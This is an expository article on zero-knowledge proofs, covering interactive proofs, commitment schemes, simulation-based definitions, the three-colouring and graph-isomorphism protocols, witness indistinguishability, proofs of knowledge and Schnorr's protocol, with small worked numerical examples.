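# Zero-Knowledge Proofs of a Secret Witness

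## What a prover, a verifier and a witness are

A zero-knowledge proof is a procedure by which one party, the prover, convinces another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Usually the prover holds a secret, the witness, that would establish the statement if the verifier could see it. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. General-purpose versions remained impractical for decades because a naive implementation would have taken the prover trillions of years even for a short task, as Thaler (2022) estimates in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*. Far more efficient constructions appeared in the 2010s. Such proofs now hide the details of payments in cryptocurrencies such as Zcash, and they can let someone prove to a website that they are over 18 without showing a passport.

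Thaler's introductory example is a password. Alice chooses a random password w and publishes y = f(w), where f is a function that anyone can compute but nobody can feasibly reverse. Later she wants to convince Bob that she is the person who published y. If she sent him w, he could check that f(w) = y, but he could then pose as her. She needs to convince him that she knows a w with f(w) = y without making it any easier for him to find w.

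### Statements that are easy to check

In the password example, the statement concerns y and the witness is w. For a Sudoku puzzle, the statement is that the puzzle has a solution, and a witness is a completed grid. To check the grid, the verifier compares it with the printed digits and confirms that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9. The relation between statements and witnesses is the set of all pairs (x, w) in which w is a correct witness for x. Instead of listing these pairs, people write a short program that checks whether a given pair is in the set.

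Graph colouring is a clearer example of how much harder it can be to find a witness than to check one. A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them. Suppose the statement is that the vertices of a given graph can be coloured with three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. A witness is such a colouring. To check a colouring of a graph with 100 vertices, the verifier looks at no more than 4,950 edges. Someone without a witness faces 3¹⁰⁰ possible colourings, about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Clever methods skip most of them, but every known method that works on all graphs takes time that grows exponentially with the number of vertices.

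Complexity theorists call a task easy if it can be solved in polynomial time and hard if it can't. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Because the definition concerns growth, solving one small puzzle quickly is little evidence that the task is easy. A laptop solves any ordinary Sudoku in an instant, but Sudoku becomes difficult when the grids grow to 25 by 25 and beyond.

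NP is the class of problems whose true statements have witnesses that are easy to check. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) defines it using a polynomial-time test P. If a statement x is true, some witness w gives P(x, w) = 1, and if x is false, every w gives 0. The length of the witness must be at most polynomial in the length of x, since the verifier must read it, but there need not be a polynomial-time way to compute the witness from x. Three-colouring is among the hardest problems in NP because any NP statement, such as the claim that a Sudoku puzzle has a solution, can be quickly translated into a graph that has a three-colouring exactly when the statement is true. Problems with this property are called NP-complete, and a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for all. Most researchers believe that no such method exists,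 though nobody has proved it.

The verifier can settle some questions alone. For example, it can decide whether two colours suffice for a graph by colouring any vertex red, its neighbours blue, their neighbours red, and so on through each connected piece. Either this produces a valid two-colouring or none exists. BPP is the class of problems that a computer can decide in polynomial time using random coin tosses, with an error probability of at most 1/3 on every input. As Goldreich and colleagues remark, every problem in BPP has a trivial zero-knowledge proof in which the prover does nothing. Proofs become interesting when the prover has some advantage over the verifier, which may be much greater computing power or extra information such as a witness.

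### Proof as a conversation

A prover can prove a statement by sending the witness, but this usually tells the verifier much more than the fact that the statement is true. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) asked how much knowledge a proof has to communicate. Their example was a graph with a Hamiltonian tour, a round trip that visits every vertex once. Showing the tour proves that one exists, but the verifier then also knows the tour. They counted as knowledge only what the recipient could not have computed unaided. A string of random bits therefore carries information but no knowledge, because anyone can produce one by tossing coins. (Making this definition exact requires a simulator, an algorithm that imitates the conversation without the prover.) By this measure, they could prove that a number is not a perfect square modulo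 m while releasing essentially no additional knowledge, whereas every short written proof then known for such a fact revealed the prime factors of m.

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff's model of proof was also new. They wrote that NP deals with proofs that can be "written down in a book", and they wanted to include those that can be "explained in class", where the listeners may interrupt with questions. László Babai independently arrived at a similar model at about the same time. The three shared the first Gödel Prize, in 1993, with Babai and his co-author Shlomo Moran.

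In an interactive proof, prover and verifier take turns to send messages about a statement x that both can see. The verifier runs in polynomial time and may toss coins, while the prover's computing power has no limit. At the end the verifier accepts or rejects. The exchange has to meet two conditions:

- Completeness: if x is true, a prover who follows the protocol makes the verifier accept with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ.
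- Soundness: if x is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most ε, whatever the prover does. This ε is the soundness error.

Thaler's definition allows both δ and ε to be as large as 1/3, a figure he describes as a convention. The most important words in the definition are "whatever the prover does", which cover even strategies that nobody has thought of yet. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, the journal version of the 1985 paper, pointed out that the verifier therefore need not trust the prover or know its program, as long as it trusts its own coins. The conditions deliberately require a convincing proof of every true statement but no refutation of false ones.

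Repeating the protocol can make the soundness error arbitrarily small. Suppose that an honest prover never fails. The verifier runs the protocol k times in a row and rejects at the first wrong answer. A cheating prover must pass every round, and earlier rounds don't help it because the verifier makes fresh random choices each time. The error therefore falls from ε to εᵏ. An error of 1/2 becomes 1/1024 after ten rounds, less than one in a million after twenty, and 2⁻¹²⁸, a common target in cryptography, after 128.

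If an honest prover sometimes fails, one failed round is only weak evidence that the statement is false, so the verifier decides by the majority of rounds. If a true statement passes each round with probability at least 2/3 and a false one with probability at most 1/3, the majority of k rounds is wrong with probability at most e^(−k/18), which is below one in ten million after 300 rounds. The probability of error never reaches zero, so Blum (1986), in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, wrote of "highly convincing (but not absolutely certain) evidence".

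If the verifier tossed no coins, the prover could predict every question, write out the whole exchange in advance and send it as an NP witness. If the verifier tossed coins but the prover sent only one message, Thaler reports that the proofs are commonly believed to reach no further than NP. With both coins and conversation, they reach every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes (the theorem IP = PSPACE).

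### Two graphs and a secret shuffle

Goldreich and colleagues gave the standard example of a conversation that does more than a written proof. Two graphs are isomorphic if they are the same graph up to the labels on the vertices. A prover who claims that two graphs are isomorphic can send a witness, the relabelling that turns one into the other. A prover who claims that they are not isomorphic has no comparable witness to send. Twenty vertices allow 20! relabellings, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and nobody knows a short certificate that would rule them all out for every pair of graphs. The best known algorithm for deciding whether two graphs are isomorphic, which Babai published in 2016, needs somewhat more than polynomial time.

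The protocol takes three steps:

1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret to pick one of the two graphs, G₀ or G₁, shuffles its labels at random and sends the resulting graph H.
2. The prover answers 0 or 1, according to the graph from which H came.
3. The verifier accepts if the answer matches the coin.

Let G₀ be the path 1–2–3–4 and G₁ the star with edges 1–2, 1–3 and 1–4. If H has the edges 3–1, 3–2 and 3–4, it must have come from the star, because no vertex of a path has three edges. In large graphs the difference may be much harder to find, but an all-powerful prover can try every relabelling and will find that H matches exactly one of the two, so an honest prover with a true claim always answers correctly.

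Now suppose the claim is false. G₀ is again the path 1–2–3–4, and G₁ is the path 2–4–1–3. There are twelve ways to lay a path over four labelled vertices, and a random shuffle of either graph produces each with probability 1/12. H therefore gives no information about the coin flip. Even with unlimited computing power, any strategy the prover uses to name one of the two graphs is right with probability exactly 1/2. Ten rounds reduce the soundness error to 1/1024. Goldreich and colleagues play all the rounds at once, with the verifier sending many shuffled graphs in one message and the prover returning one bit for each.

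An honest verifier learns only bits that it chose itself. A dishonest one could send a different graph that it knows is isomorphic to G₀ or G₁, without knowing which, and learn the answer from the prover. Thaler sketches a fix in which the verifier must first prove that it already knows the answer, without revealing it.

The shuffling protocol works only if the verifier's coin stays secret, because a prover who saw it could always answer correctly. Babai's version of interactive proofs, the Arthur–Merlin game, is public-coin, meaning that the verifier sends only its random bits and the prover sees them all. The shuffling protocol fails under this rule, but Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that any problem with a secret-coin proof also has a public-coin one, with at most two more messages.

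### Arguments, one-way functions and commitments

Interactive proofs are sound even against provers with unlimited computing power. In 1986 Gilles Brassard, David Chaum and Claude Crépeau proposed a weaker requirement, soundness against provers that run in polynomial time. A protocol that meets only this requirement is called an argument. A false statement may well have a convincing argument, but finding it would take an impractical amount of computation. Brassard and his co-authors at first called these protocols "interactive proofs" too, which according to Goldreich and colleagues created "an enormous amount of confusion". The distinction concerns only cheating provers. An honest prover who holds a witness may need little computing power in either kind of protocol.

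Because arguments only need to be sound against provers with realistic resources, they can use cryptography that such provers cannot break. The basic ingredient of this cryptography is the one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse on a random input, like the f in Alice's password scheme. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that some problems in NP have no fast solution. There are good candidates, and the best known is exponentiation in a cyclic group.

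A group is a set with an operation that behaves like multiplication. For example, the powers of 2 leave the remainders 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1 when divided by 23, and then the sequence repeats. These eleven numbers form a cyclic group, which means that repeatedly multiplying one element, the generator (here 2), by itself produces all the others. Computing a power is quick even when the exponent has hundreds of digits, because repeated squaring doubles the exponent at each step. The discrete logarithm problem is the reverse task, such as finding the exponent i for which 2ⁱ leaves the remainder 13.

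Here the list shows that i is 7. In a well-chosen group that is too large to list, there is no known fast method for finding i on an ordinary computer. Thaler's example of a group in actual use is Curve25519, which is built from the points of an elliptic curve and has about 2²⁵² elements. The best known attack takes about 2¹²⁶ steps, close to the square root of the group's size. A large quantum computer could find discrete logarithms in polynomial time using Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm.

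A hash function compresses an input of any length to a short string, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. There are more inputs than outputs, so some inputs must share an output. The function is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. Finding such a pair by hashing random inputs takes about as many tries as the square root of the number of possible outputs, or 2¹²⁸ for 256 bits.

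Both tools serve to build commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. The committer sends a value that fixes a message m, and may later open it by revealing m and some extra data. The scheme is hiding if the receiver learns nothing about m from the commitment, and binding if the committer cannot open it to a different message. In one simple scheme, the committer hashes m together with a long random string and sends the result. Collision resistance makes this binding, but hiding requires further assumptions about the hash function.

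Torben Pedersen's 1991 scheme uses a cyclic group of prime order with two public elements g and h, chosen so that nobody knows which power of g equals h. To commit to m, the committer picks a random exponent r and sends c = gᵐhʳ. To open c, the committer reveals m and r, and the receiver checks that gᵐhʳ equals c. In the small group above, with g = 2 and h = 3, committing to m = 5 with r = 4 gives 9 × 12 = 108, which is 16 modulo 23. Committing to m = 6 with r = 8 also gives 16. Every possible m has exactly one r that gives 16, so c reveals nothing about m, even to a receiver with unlimited computing power.

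Binding is more fragile. Anyone who has both openings can compute (5 − 6)/(8 − 4) modulo 11, the order of the group. Dividing by 4 modulo 11 means multiplying by 3, because 4 × 3 leaves a remainder of 1, so the result is 8. In the group, 2⁸ equals 3, which is h. Two openings of one commitment thus reveal the discrete logarithm of h, so a committer who could produce them in a large group could solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

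No commitment scheme can be both hiding and binding against parties with unlimited computing power. If only one message fits a given commitment, a receiver with unlimited time can find it by trying all openings, and if several fit, a committer with unlimited time can find an opening for each. A prover with unlimited computing power could open a Pedersen commitment to a different value, so a protocol that relies on these commitments is an argument rather than a proof. Commitments that bind even such a prover allow a proof, but a verifier with enough computing power could then read the committed values.

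## How a proof can reveal nothing but its truth

If knowledge is only what the recipient could not have computed alone, a proof conveys none when the verifier could have produced the whole conversation without the prover. The algorithm that produces this conversation is called the simulator. It receives the statement but not the witness and, like the verifier, must run in polynomial time.

### The simulation definition

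The verifier's view of a conversation consists of the statement, its own coin tosses and the messages it received. A proof system with prover P is zero-knowledge if every efficient verifier V\* has an efficient simulator S, meaning that for every true statement x, no efficient test can distinguish the output of S(x) from the view of V\* after a conversation with P about x. This must hold even for verifiers that ignore the protocol and send arbitrary messages.

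A test here is an efficient algorithm that reads a view and outputs 0 or 1. Suppose it outputs 1 with probability p on real views and q on simulated ones. The definition requires the gap between p and q to be negligible, meaning smaller than 1/nᶜ for every constant c once the statement length n is large enough.

The definition doesn't need to list the secrets that the prover wants to protect. Suppose V\* could learn something useful from the conversation, such as part of the witness, by applying an efficient algorithm A to its view. Then A would succeed about as often on the output of the simulator S, because otherwise its success rate could be used to distinguish simulated views from real ones. So V\* could have run S and then A without interacting with the prover. The argument works for any efficient A, and hence for any goal the verifier might have.

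The definition also rules out the protocol in which the prover just sends the witness. A simulator for that protocol would have to output a correct witness for every true statement, so it would be a fast method for finding witnesses. The definition concerns the verifier's whole view rather than its verdict because, as Goldreich and colleagues point out, an honest verifier always accepts a true statement, and anyone can simulate that verdict even if the prover reveals everything.

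The guarantee covers only what is in the verifier's view. The model has no clock, for example, so the guarantee does not cover what a real verifier can learn from the time the prover takes to answer. Goldreich and colleagues note that practical uses would need a modified definition.

### Perfect, statistical and computational

Zero knowledge comes in three strengths, depending on how closely the simulation must match the real view. In perfect zero knowledge, simulated and real views have the same probability distribution. In statistical zero knowledge, the distributions may differ by a negligible amount, so even a test with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. Computational zero knowledge, the version defined above, requires only that efficient tests fail to tell them apart. This matters when the witness must stay secret for a long time, because someone who stores the transcript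 of a computationally zero-knowledge proof and breaks its cryptography decades later may learn the witness.

A protocol may also be zero-knowledge only against an honest verifier, one that follows the instructions but keeps a record of the exchange. Goldreich and colleagues' protocol for proving that two graphs, G₀ and G₁, are isomorphic shows how much harder it is to protect against a dishonest verifier. The prover knows a relabelling that turns one graph into the other. It shuffles the labels of G₁ at random and sends the result, H. The verifier tosses a coin to choose G₀ or G₁ and asks how H matches it, and the prover sends the relabelling. If the two graphs are not isomorphic, H can match at most one of them, so a cheating prover fails at least half the time.

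A simulator can easily produce an honest verifier's view by tossing the coin first, shuffling the graph it picks, and writing down the coin, the shuffled graph and the relabelling. But a dishonest verifier could base its question on H, for instance by asking about G₁ whenever vertices 1 and 2 of H are joined. Transcripts made with a fair coin would not always follow that rule. The simulator has to work for every such strategy, and Goldreich and colleagues warn that "we cannot really trust our intuition in such matters".

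The simulator runs the program of V\* itself. It guesses the question, shuffles the corresponding graph and sends the result, H, to V\*. If V\* asks the guessed question, the simulator answers it and records the exchange. If not, the simulator resets V\* to its state before the round and tries again. Since G₀ and G₁ are isomorphic, a random shuffle of either has the same distribution, so H is independent of the guess. The guess is therefore right exactly half the time, a round takes two tries on average, and the recorded views have the same distribution as the real ones.

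A proof is often one step in a longer protocol, and the verifier already has information z from earlier steps. The last refinement, auxiliary input, gives the same z to V\* and to the simulator, and requires the simulation to work for every z. The verifier could then have computed from z alone anything it can compute from z and the conversation.

### Three colours and one open edge

Proofs of graph isomorphism cover only a narrow set of statements. Goldreich and colleagues' most important protocol proves that a graph has a three-colouring. Because three-colouring is NP-complete, the protocol can be used to prove any statement in NP. They first describe it with locked boxes. Commitments are the digital equivalent of these boxes.

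Take the graph of a pentagonal prism: two rings of five vertices, one above the other, with each upper vertex joined to the one below it. It has ten vertices and fifteen edges. One valid colouring runs red, green, red, green, blue around the top and green, blue, green, blue, red around the bottom. A round of the protocol goes as follows:

1. The prover picks one of the six ways to rename the three colours at random. Say red becomes blue, green becomes red and blue becomes green.
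2. The prover commits to the new colour of each vertex separately, and sends the ten commitments.
3. The verifier picks one of the fifteen edges at random.
4. The prover opens the commitments at the two ends of that edge. The verifier rejects if an opening is invalid, if the colours are the same or if either is not one of the three.

If the verifier picks the edge between the first upper vertex and the one below it, it sees blue and red. There are six ordered pairs of different colours, and each of the six renamings produces a different one, so the verifier always sees a random pair. The prover draws a new renaming in every round, because otherwise the verifier could piece the colouring together edge by edge.

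If the graph has no three-colouring, at least one edge must have a fault, because the commitments are binding and the prover has settled on a colour for every vertex by the end of step 2. The verifier picks a faulty edge with probability at least 1/15, so a cheating prover survives a round with probability at most 14/15. The prover can reach this limit on some fifteen-edge graphs, such as four vertices all joined to one another with a chain of nine more edges attached, which can be coloured with a single clash. Six vertices all joined to one another also make fifteen edges, but any colouring of that graph has at least three clashes, so the prover survives with probability at most 12/15.

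A single round is thus very weak evidence. After k rounds the soundness error is at most (14/15)ᵏ, so it takes 402 rounds to bring this bound below 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. Goldreich and colleagues prescribe m² rounds for a graph with m edges, which brings the error below e⁻ᵐ. For fifteen edges, that means 225 rounds and an error below one in three million. Larger graphs need many more rounds, and each round requires a new commitment for every vertex.

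### Fifteen tries a round

The simulator for this protocol has no colouring and may be unable to find one. It works round by round:

1. It guesses which edge V\* will ask for, and picks two different colours at random for the ends of that edge.
2. It commits to those two colours, and to 0, which is not a colour, at every other vertex.
3. It gives the commitments to V\* and reads the reply.
4. If V\* asks for the guessed edge, the simulator opens it and records the round. Otherwise it discards the attempt, rewinds V\* to the start of the round and makes a new guess.

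If the commitments hide their contents, V\*'s choice of edge cannot depend on the guess, whatever strategy V\* uses. The guess is then right with probability about 1/15, so a round takes about fifteen tries and the whole simulation of 402 rounds takes about 6,030. Every edge has the same chance of matching the guess, so after the failed tries are discarded, each edge appears in the record as often as V\* would have chosen it in a real proof.

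The simulator can produce a convincing transcript without a witness, even for a graph with no colouring, because it can rewind the verifier. A prover can't, so if it sends bad commitments, it has only one chance to answer the verifier's question. The real protocol convinces the verifier because the verifier knows it chose the edge after receiving the commitments. A transcript doesn't establish that order, and the verifier could have produced it with the simulator, so showing it to a third party proves nothing.

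Goldreich and colleagues show that any test that could tell a simulated record, full of commitments to 0, from a real one would break the commitments. Suppose a test accepts real and simulated records of 402 rounds with probabilities that differ by some gap. Consider the mixed records in which the first i rounds are real and the rest simulated. Going from i = 0 to i = 402 replaces one round at a time, so at least one replacement must account for at least 1/402 of the gap.

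The test can then be used to attack the commitments. Suppose someone who knows a colouring of a graph with n vertices is given a pile of 3n commitments, which hide either all zeros or n copies of each colour. They pick a random edge, rename the colours at random, and make fresh commitments to the renamed colours at the two ends of the edge. For every other vertex, they take a commitment from the part of the pile that should hold its renamed colour. The result is exactly what the simulator sends if the pile hides zeros, and what the real prover sends if it hides colours. When V\* asks for the chosen edge, the test's answer therefore gives some information about the contents of the pile, which hiding commitments should prevent.

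This attack needs a colouring of the graph, which an attacker on the commitments might be unable to compute. The theorem therefore assumes that the commitments hide their contents even from attackers with useful information built in for each input length, a property called non-uniform security. Goldreich and colleagues did not know whether ordinary security would be enough.

Their commitments bind even a prover with unlimited power, so the protocol is a proof and its zero knowledge is computational. With Pedersen commitments, a commitment to 0 would have exactly the same distribution as a commitment to a colour, so the simulation would be perfect, but the protocol would be an argument. Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau obtained perfect zero-knowledge arguments for all of NP in a similar way, assuming that factoring is hard.

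Goldreich and colleagues call the ratio of the simulator's running time to the verifier's the knowledge tightness of a protocol. It limits how much computation the verifier can gain from the proof. For isomorphism the ratio is a constant, and for three-colouring it is m, the number of edges. A verifier that spends an hour on a proof about the prism learns nothing it could not have computed alone in about fifteen hours, but for a graph with a million edges the definition allows it to gain the equivalent of a century of computation. Goldreich and colleagues considered tightness the most important measure of efficiency, and noted that protocols with constant tightness exist for all of NP.

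### Everything with a witness, and beyond

To prove in zero knowledge that a Sudoku puzzle has a solution, both parties use the standard translation to turn the puzzle into a graph, and the prover then shows that the graph has a three-colouring. The translation must also turn a solution of the puzzle into a colouring, or a prover with ordinary computing power could not carry out the proof. The usual definitions of NP-completeness don't require this, but the standard translations do it. The verifier knows the original puzzle as well as the graph, which could in principle help it extract information. Goldreich and colleagues rule this out on the grounds that one can efficiently recover the puzzle from the graph, and the simulator for auxiliary input also covers this case.

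The only cryptographic ingredient is a commitment scheme, and Moni Naor, Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo and others showed that any one-way function can be used to build one. So if (non-uniformly secure) one-way functions exist, every statement in NP has a zero-knowledge proof. Goldreich and colleagues used this to design other protocols. They first wrote a protocol that is secure as long as everyone follows the rules, then had each party prove in zero knowledge that each of its messages follows from the rules and its secret data. That claim is always an NP statement, with the secret data as the witness.

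Zero-knowledge proofs, like interactive proofs, extend beyond NP. Impagliazzo and Moti Yung announced that everything with an interactive proof has a zero-knowledge one under the same assumption, and Michael Ben-Or and six co-authors published a proof in 1988. The construction starts from a public-coin protocol, whose verifier doesn't need to read the prover's messages until the end. The prover sends commitments to its messages instead of the messages themselves. The claim that the hidden messages would have made the verifier accept is then an NP statement, with the openings as its witness, and the prover proves it using the three-colouring protocol. Because IP = PSPACE, zero-knowledge proofs exist for every problem that a computer can decide with polynomial memory.

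### One after another, or all at once

The 402 rounds run in sequence, and the simulator handles them one at a time. Several proofs given one after another can be simulated the same way. A verifier may use what it saw in earlier proofs to choose its questions in later ones, but under the auxiliary-input definition this doesn't help it. The simulator for each proof receives the earlier simulated transcripts as its z, and the small errors of the separate simulations add up to an error that is still negligible for any polynomial number of proofs.

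Sequential rounds are slow, however, because each one requires another exchange of messages over a network. The prover could go much faster by sending all 402 sets of commitments at once, receiving 402 edges and opening the commitments for those edges, with the same soundness error. But the simulator would then have to guess all the edges in advance, with a success probability of 15⁻⁴⁰², about one in 10⁴⁷³. It couldn't correct its guesses one by one either, because V\* may choose each edge by a rule that depends on all the commitments. Replacing one set could then change the edges chosen for all the others.

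If one simulator fails, the parallel protocol may still leak nothing, because another simulator might work. Goldreich and Hugo Krawczyk proved that, unless graph isomorphism is easy, no simulator for the parallel isomorphism protocol can succeed if it uses V\* as a black box, only feeding it messages and reading the replies. For about fifteen years all known simulators were of this kind, and cryptographers took the limits of such simulators to be the limits of zero knowledge. Goldreich's tutorial *Zero-Knowledge* recounts that a new argument for NP then appeared whose simulator used the code of V\* and achieved what black-box simulators cannot. A black-box impossibility result could therefore no longer settle whether the three-colouring protocol leaks anything when run in parallel.

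Holmgren, Lombardi and Rothblum settled the question in *Fiat-Shamir via List-Recoverable Codes* (2021) by proving that the parallel protocol is not zero-knowledge if learning with errors is hard. Learning with errors is the problem of solving many linear equations whose right-hand sides contain small random errors, and much recent cryptography relies on its hardness. The proof builds on a connection that Cynthia Dwork, Naor, Omer Reingold and Larry Stockmeyer observed in 1999. Consider a verifier that computes its questions by applying a hash function to the prover's commitments. Suppose that, for an uncolourable graph, no efficient prover can find commitments whose hashed questions it can answer. If this verifier had a simulator, we could run it on an uncolourable graph. If the simulator output an accepting transcript, it would have found such commitments, contradicting the assumption about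 the hash function. If it failed, it would distinguish colourable graphs from uncolourable ones, which is infeasible when the graphs come from a suitably hard source. So there is no simulator. Holmgren and colleagues' main work was to construct such a hash function.

The result depends on the commitment scheme. Goldreich, commenting on Holmgren and colleagues' paper, called the conjecture it refuted "vaguely stated" because the original protocol leaves the scheme open. The refutation uses a specific, natural one. A verifier who derives its questions from a hash gains a transcript that convinces other people, since they can check that the questions came from the hash, but the refutation doesn't show that the verifier can recover the colouring.

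Other protocols fail much more badly. Feige and Shamir (1990), in *Witness Indistinguishable and Witness Hiding Protocols*, designed a zero-knowledge protocol for discrete logarithms that reveals the secret when two copies run in parallel. The verifier first tries to guess the secret exponent w. If it fails, as it almost certainly will, it sends 0, and the prover gives an ordinary zero-knowledge proof that it knows w. If it succeeds, it sends 1 and proves to the prover that it knows w, and the prover then sends w. A single copy is zero-knowledge because the prover reveals w only to a verifier that already knows it. With two copies, a cheating verifier can send 0 to one prover and 1 to the other, then relay the first prover's proof to the second, message by message, which convinces the second prover to send w.

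Nobody would use this protocol, but it shows that zero knowledge alone does not guarantee safety when proofs overlap. One way to repair the parallel three-colouring protocol is to have the verifier commit to all its questions before it sees the prover's commitments. This requires extra messages.

### Hiding which witness, and hiding the witness

Feige and Shamir proposed two properties weaker than zero knowledge for cases in which proofs must run side by side. One of them, witness indistinguishability, requires that for any two witnesses w₁ and w₂ of the same statement, the verifier cannot tell which one the prover is using, even if it knows both. The definition needs no simulator. Every zero-knowledge protocol has this property because the simulator works without a witness, so its output is indistinguishable from both the conversation with w₁ and the conversation with w₂, and the two conversations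 are therefore indistinguishable from each other.

Witness indistinguishability survives any mixture of sequential, parallel and interleaved runs, as long as the number of runs is polynomial. Suppose a verifier could tell 402 parallel runs with w₁ from 402 runs with w₂. If the runs are switched from w₁ to w₂ one at a time, some single switch must make a noticeable difference. The verifier could then detect that switch in a single run by playing the prover's part in the other 401 itself, since it may know both witnesses. This would contradict the witness indistinguishability of a single run. A simulator for zero knowledge has no witness, so it can't fill in the other runs. The parallel three-colouring protocol is therefore witness indistinguishable, though not zero-knowledge in general. Under stronger assumptions, *Derandomization in Cryptography* (Barak, Ong and Vadhan, 2005) constructs witness-indistinguishable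 proofs for all of NP that consist of a single message with no prior setup. Zero-knowledge proofs of this kind exist only for easy problems.

A witness-indistinguishable proof can still reveal a witness. If a statement has only one witness, a prover that sends it in plain text satisfies the definition. The same can happen when a statement has several witnesses. Suppose that a graph has only one three-colouring apart from renaming the colours, which gives it six witnesses. A prover that renames the colours at random and then reveals the whole colouring gives the verifier a witness. The proof is still perfectly witness indistinguishable, because all six witnesses lead to the same distribution of messages.

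Most applications need witness hiding, which means that taking part in the protocol does not help the verifier compute any witness it could not have computed before. Unlike zero knowledge, witness hiding is defined for statements drawn at random from some source, so the prover may reveal the secret on rare inputs. Witness hiding alone isn't preserved when the protocol is run in parallel, as the protocol for discrete logarithms shows. But Feige and Shamir proved that witness indistinguishability implies witness hiding when a statement has two independent witnesses, meaning roughly that knowing one doesn't help find the other.

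Such statements are simple to create. In the password example, Alice publishes two values, y₁ = f(w₁) and y₂ = f(w₂), keeps one password and throws the other away. She then proves that she knows a password for at least one of the values. Suppose Bob could extract a password from these proofs, and someone wants to reverse f on a given value y. They pick a password w′, put f(w′) and y in random order, and play Alice's part with Bob, which they can do because they know w′. Bob produces a password for one of the two values. He can't tell which password was in use, so at least half the time the one he finds belongs to y. This reverses f, which was supposed to be infeasible. All of Alice's proofs can run in parallel, so the method is useful for logging in with a few messages.

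Witness hiding protects only whole witnesses. Bob might learn some of the digits of Alice's password, as long as he can't complete it, and he may keep a transcript that proves to others that Alice took part. Such a transcript is sometimes useful. A digital signature can't be zero-knowledge, since anyone could use a simulator to forge signatures, but it can be witness hiding. It then shows everyone that the signer approved the message while keeping the signing key secret. Feige and Shamir considered their notions inadequate where the statement has a single witness and the verifier must not gain any new ability.

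## How a prover shows that it knows a secret

Soundness protects the verifier against false statements, but some statements can't be false. Every element of the group of powers of 2 modulo 23 is 2ⁱ for some i, and the verifier can check that 13 belongs to the group by computing that 13¹¹ leaves the remainder 1. Alice therefore doesn't need to prove that 13 has a discrete logarithm, but she can still prove that she knows it. In a group too large to list, only someone who started from the exponent can truthfully claim to know the logarithm, so Alice can use this claim to identify herself.

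Feige, Fiat and Shamir (1987), in *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity*, pointed out that the usual definition of a proof is useless for showing knowledge of a secret, because a verifier that always accepts satisfies it. They wanted the verifier's decision to depend on what the prover knows. As an example, which they admitted was technically inaccurate, they described a mathematician who convinces a sceptic that he has settled Fermat's last theorem, then an open problem, without revealing whether he has found a proof or a counterexample.

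### What it means to know something

It is hard to say when a machine knows a secret. In *On Σ-protocols*, Damgård (2010) asks whether the secret must appear in the machine's memory at some point or may be encoded somewhere in its program, and how anyone could tell.

Feige and colleagues worked through several tempting tests. Suppose the prover claims to know the two prime factors of a number n. Finding square roots modulo n is as hard as factoring n, so the prover might offer the square roots of some random numbers as evidence. This is good evidence if the verifier chose the numbers, but not if the prover did, because it may have chosen the roots first and squared them. The verifier still can't factor n from the answers, but someone else could use the same prover to factor it by squaring a number they chose and asking for a root of the result. With n = 77, they could square 10 to get 23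 and ask for a square root of 23, which has the roots 10, 32, 45 and 67. The prover can't tell which one they started from, so half the time it returns a root that helps them. If it returns 45, the difference 45 − 10 = 35 shares the factor 7 with 77.

Formally, a prover knows a witness if an efficient algorithm, the extractor, can compute the witness by using the prover. The extractor can run the prover, reset it to an earlier state and run it again with different questions. Feige and colleagues required the extractor to succeed almost always whenever the prover convinces the verifier with non-negligible probability, meaning at least 1/nᶜ for some constant c once the statement length n is large enough.

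Bellare and Goldreich (1992), in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, found a gap in this requirement. A prover might succeed with probability 1/n on some statements, 1/n² on others, 1/n³ on others, and so on without end. Its success rate is then neither negligible nor non-negligible, and the older definition requires nothing of the extractor. The gap matters when one party reveals something only to someone who proves they already know it. In one of the paper's examples, a device decrypts a message only for a person who proves they already know what it says. The proof that such a protocol leaks nothing uses a simulator, which must get the secret out of the other party and so needs an extractor that works for every statement.

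Their definition removes the threshold. Let p be the probability that a given prover convinces the verifier of a statement x, and let κ be the knowledge error, the highest probability with which a prover may convince the verifier without knowing a witness. For every prover with p > κ, the extractor must output a witness in at most |x|ᶜ/(p − κ) expected steps, where |x| is the length of x and c is a constant. This bound falls as p rises. One round of the graph isomorphism protocol has a knowledge error of 1/2, and Bellare and Goldreich proved that running m rounds in sequence reduces the error to essentially κᵐ.

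Their definition places no condition on false statements. They treat soundness as a separate property, which some applications don't need. In a login system, for example, everyone agrees beforehand that each user's public value has a witness.

### Schnorr's protocol

Schnorr (1991), in *Efficient Signature Generation by Smart Cards*, gave a fast way to prove knowledge of a discrete logarithm. The version here differs only by a change of sign. Alice has a secret w and publishes h = gʷ. In the small group, g = 2, w = 7 and h = 13.

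1. Alice picks a random number r from 0 to 10, called the nonce because she must use it only once, and sends the commitment a = gʳ. If r = 4, then a = 16.
2. Bob sends a random challenge e from 0 to 10, say 3.
3. Alice sends the response z = r + ew modulo 11. Here 4 + 21 = 25, which leaves 3.
4. Bob accepts if gᶻ equals a × hᵉ modulo 23. The left side is 2³ = 8. On the right, 13³ leaves 12, and 16 × 12 = 192 leaves 8.

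The two sides are equal because gʳ⁺ᵉʷ = gʳ · (gʷ)ᵉ. Almost all of Alice's work is the exponentiation in step 1, which her card can do while it is idle. In Schnorr's design, the card then only had to multiply a 140-bit number by a 72-bit one.

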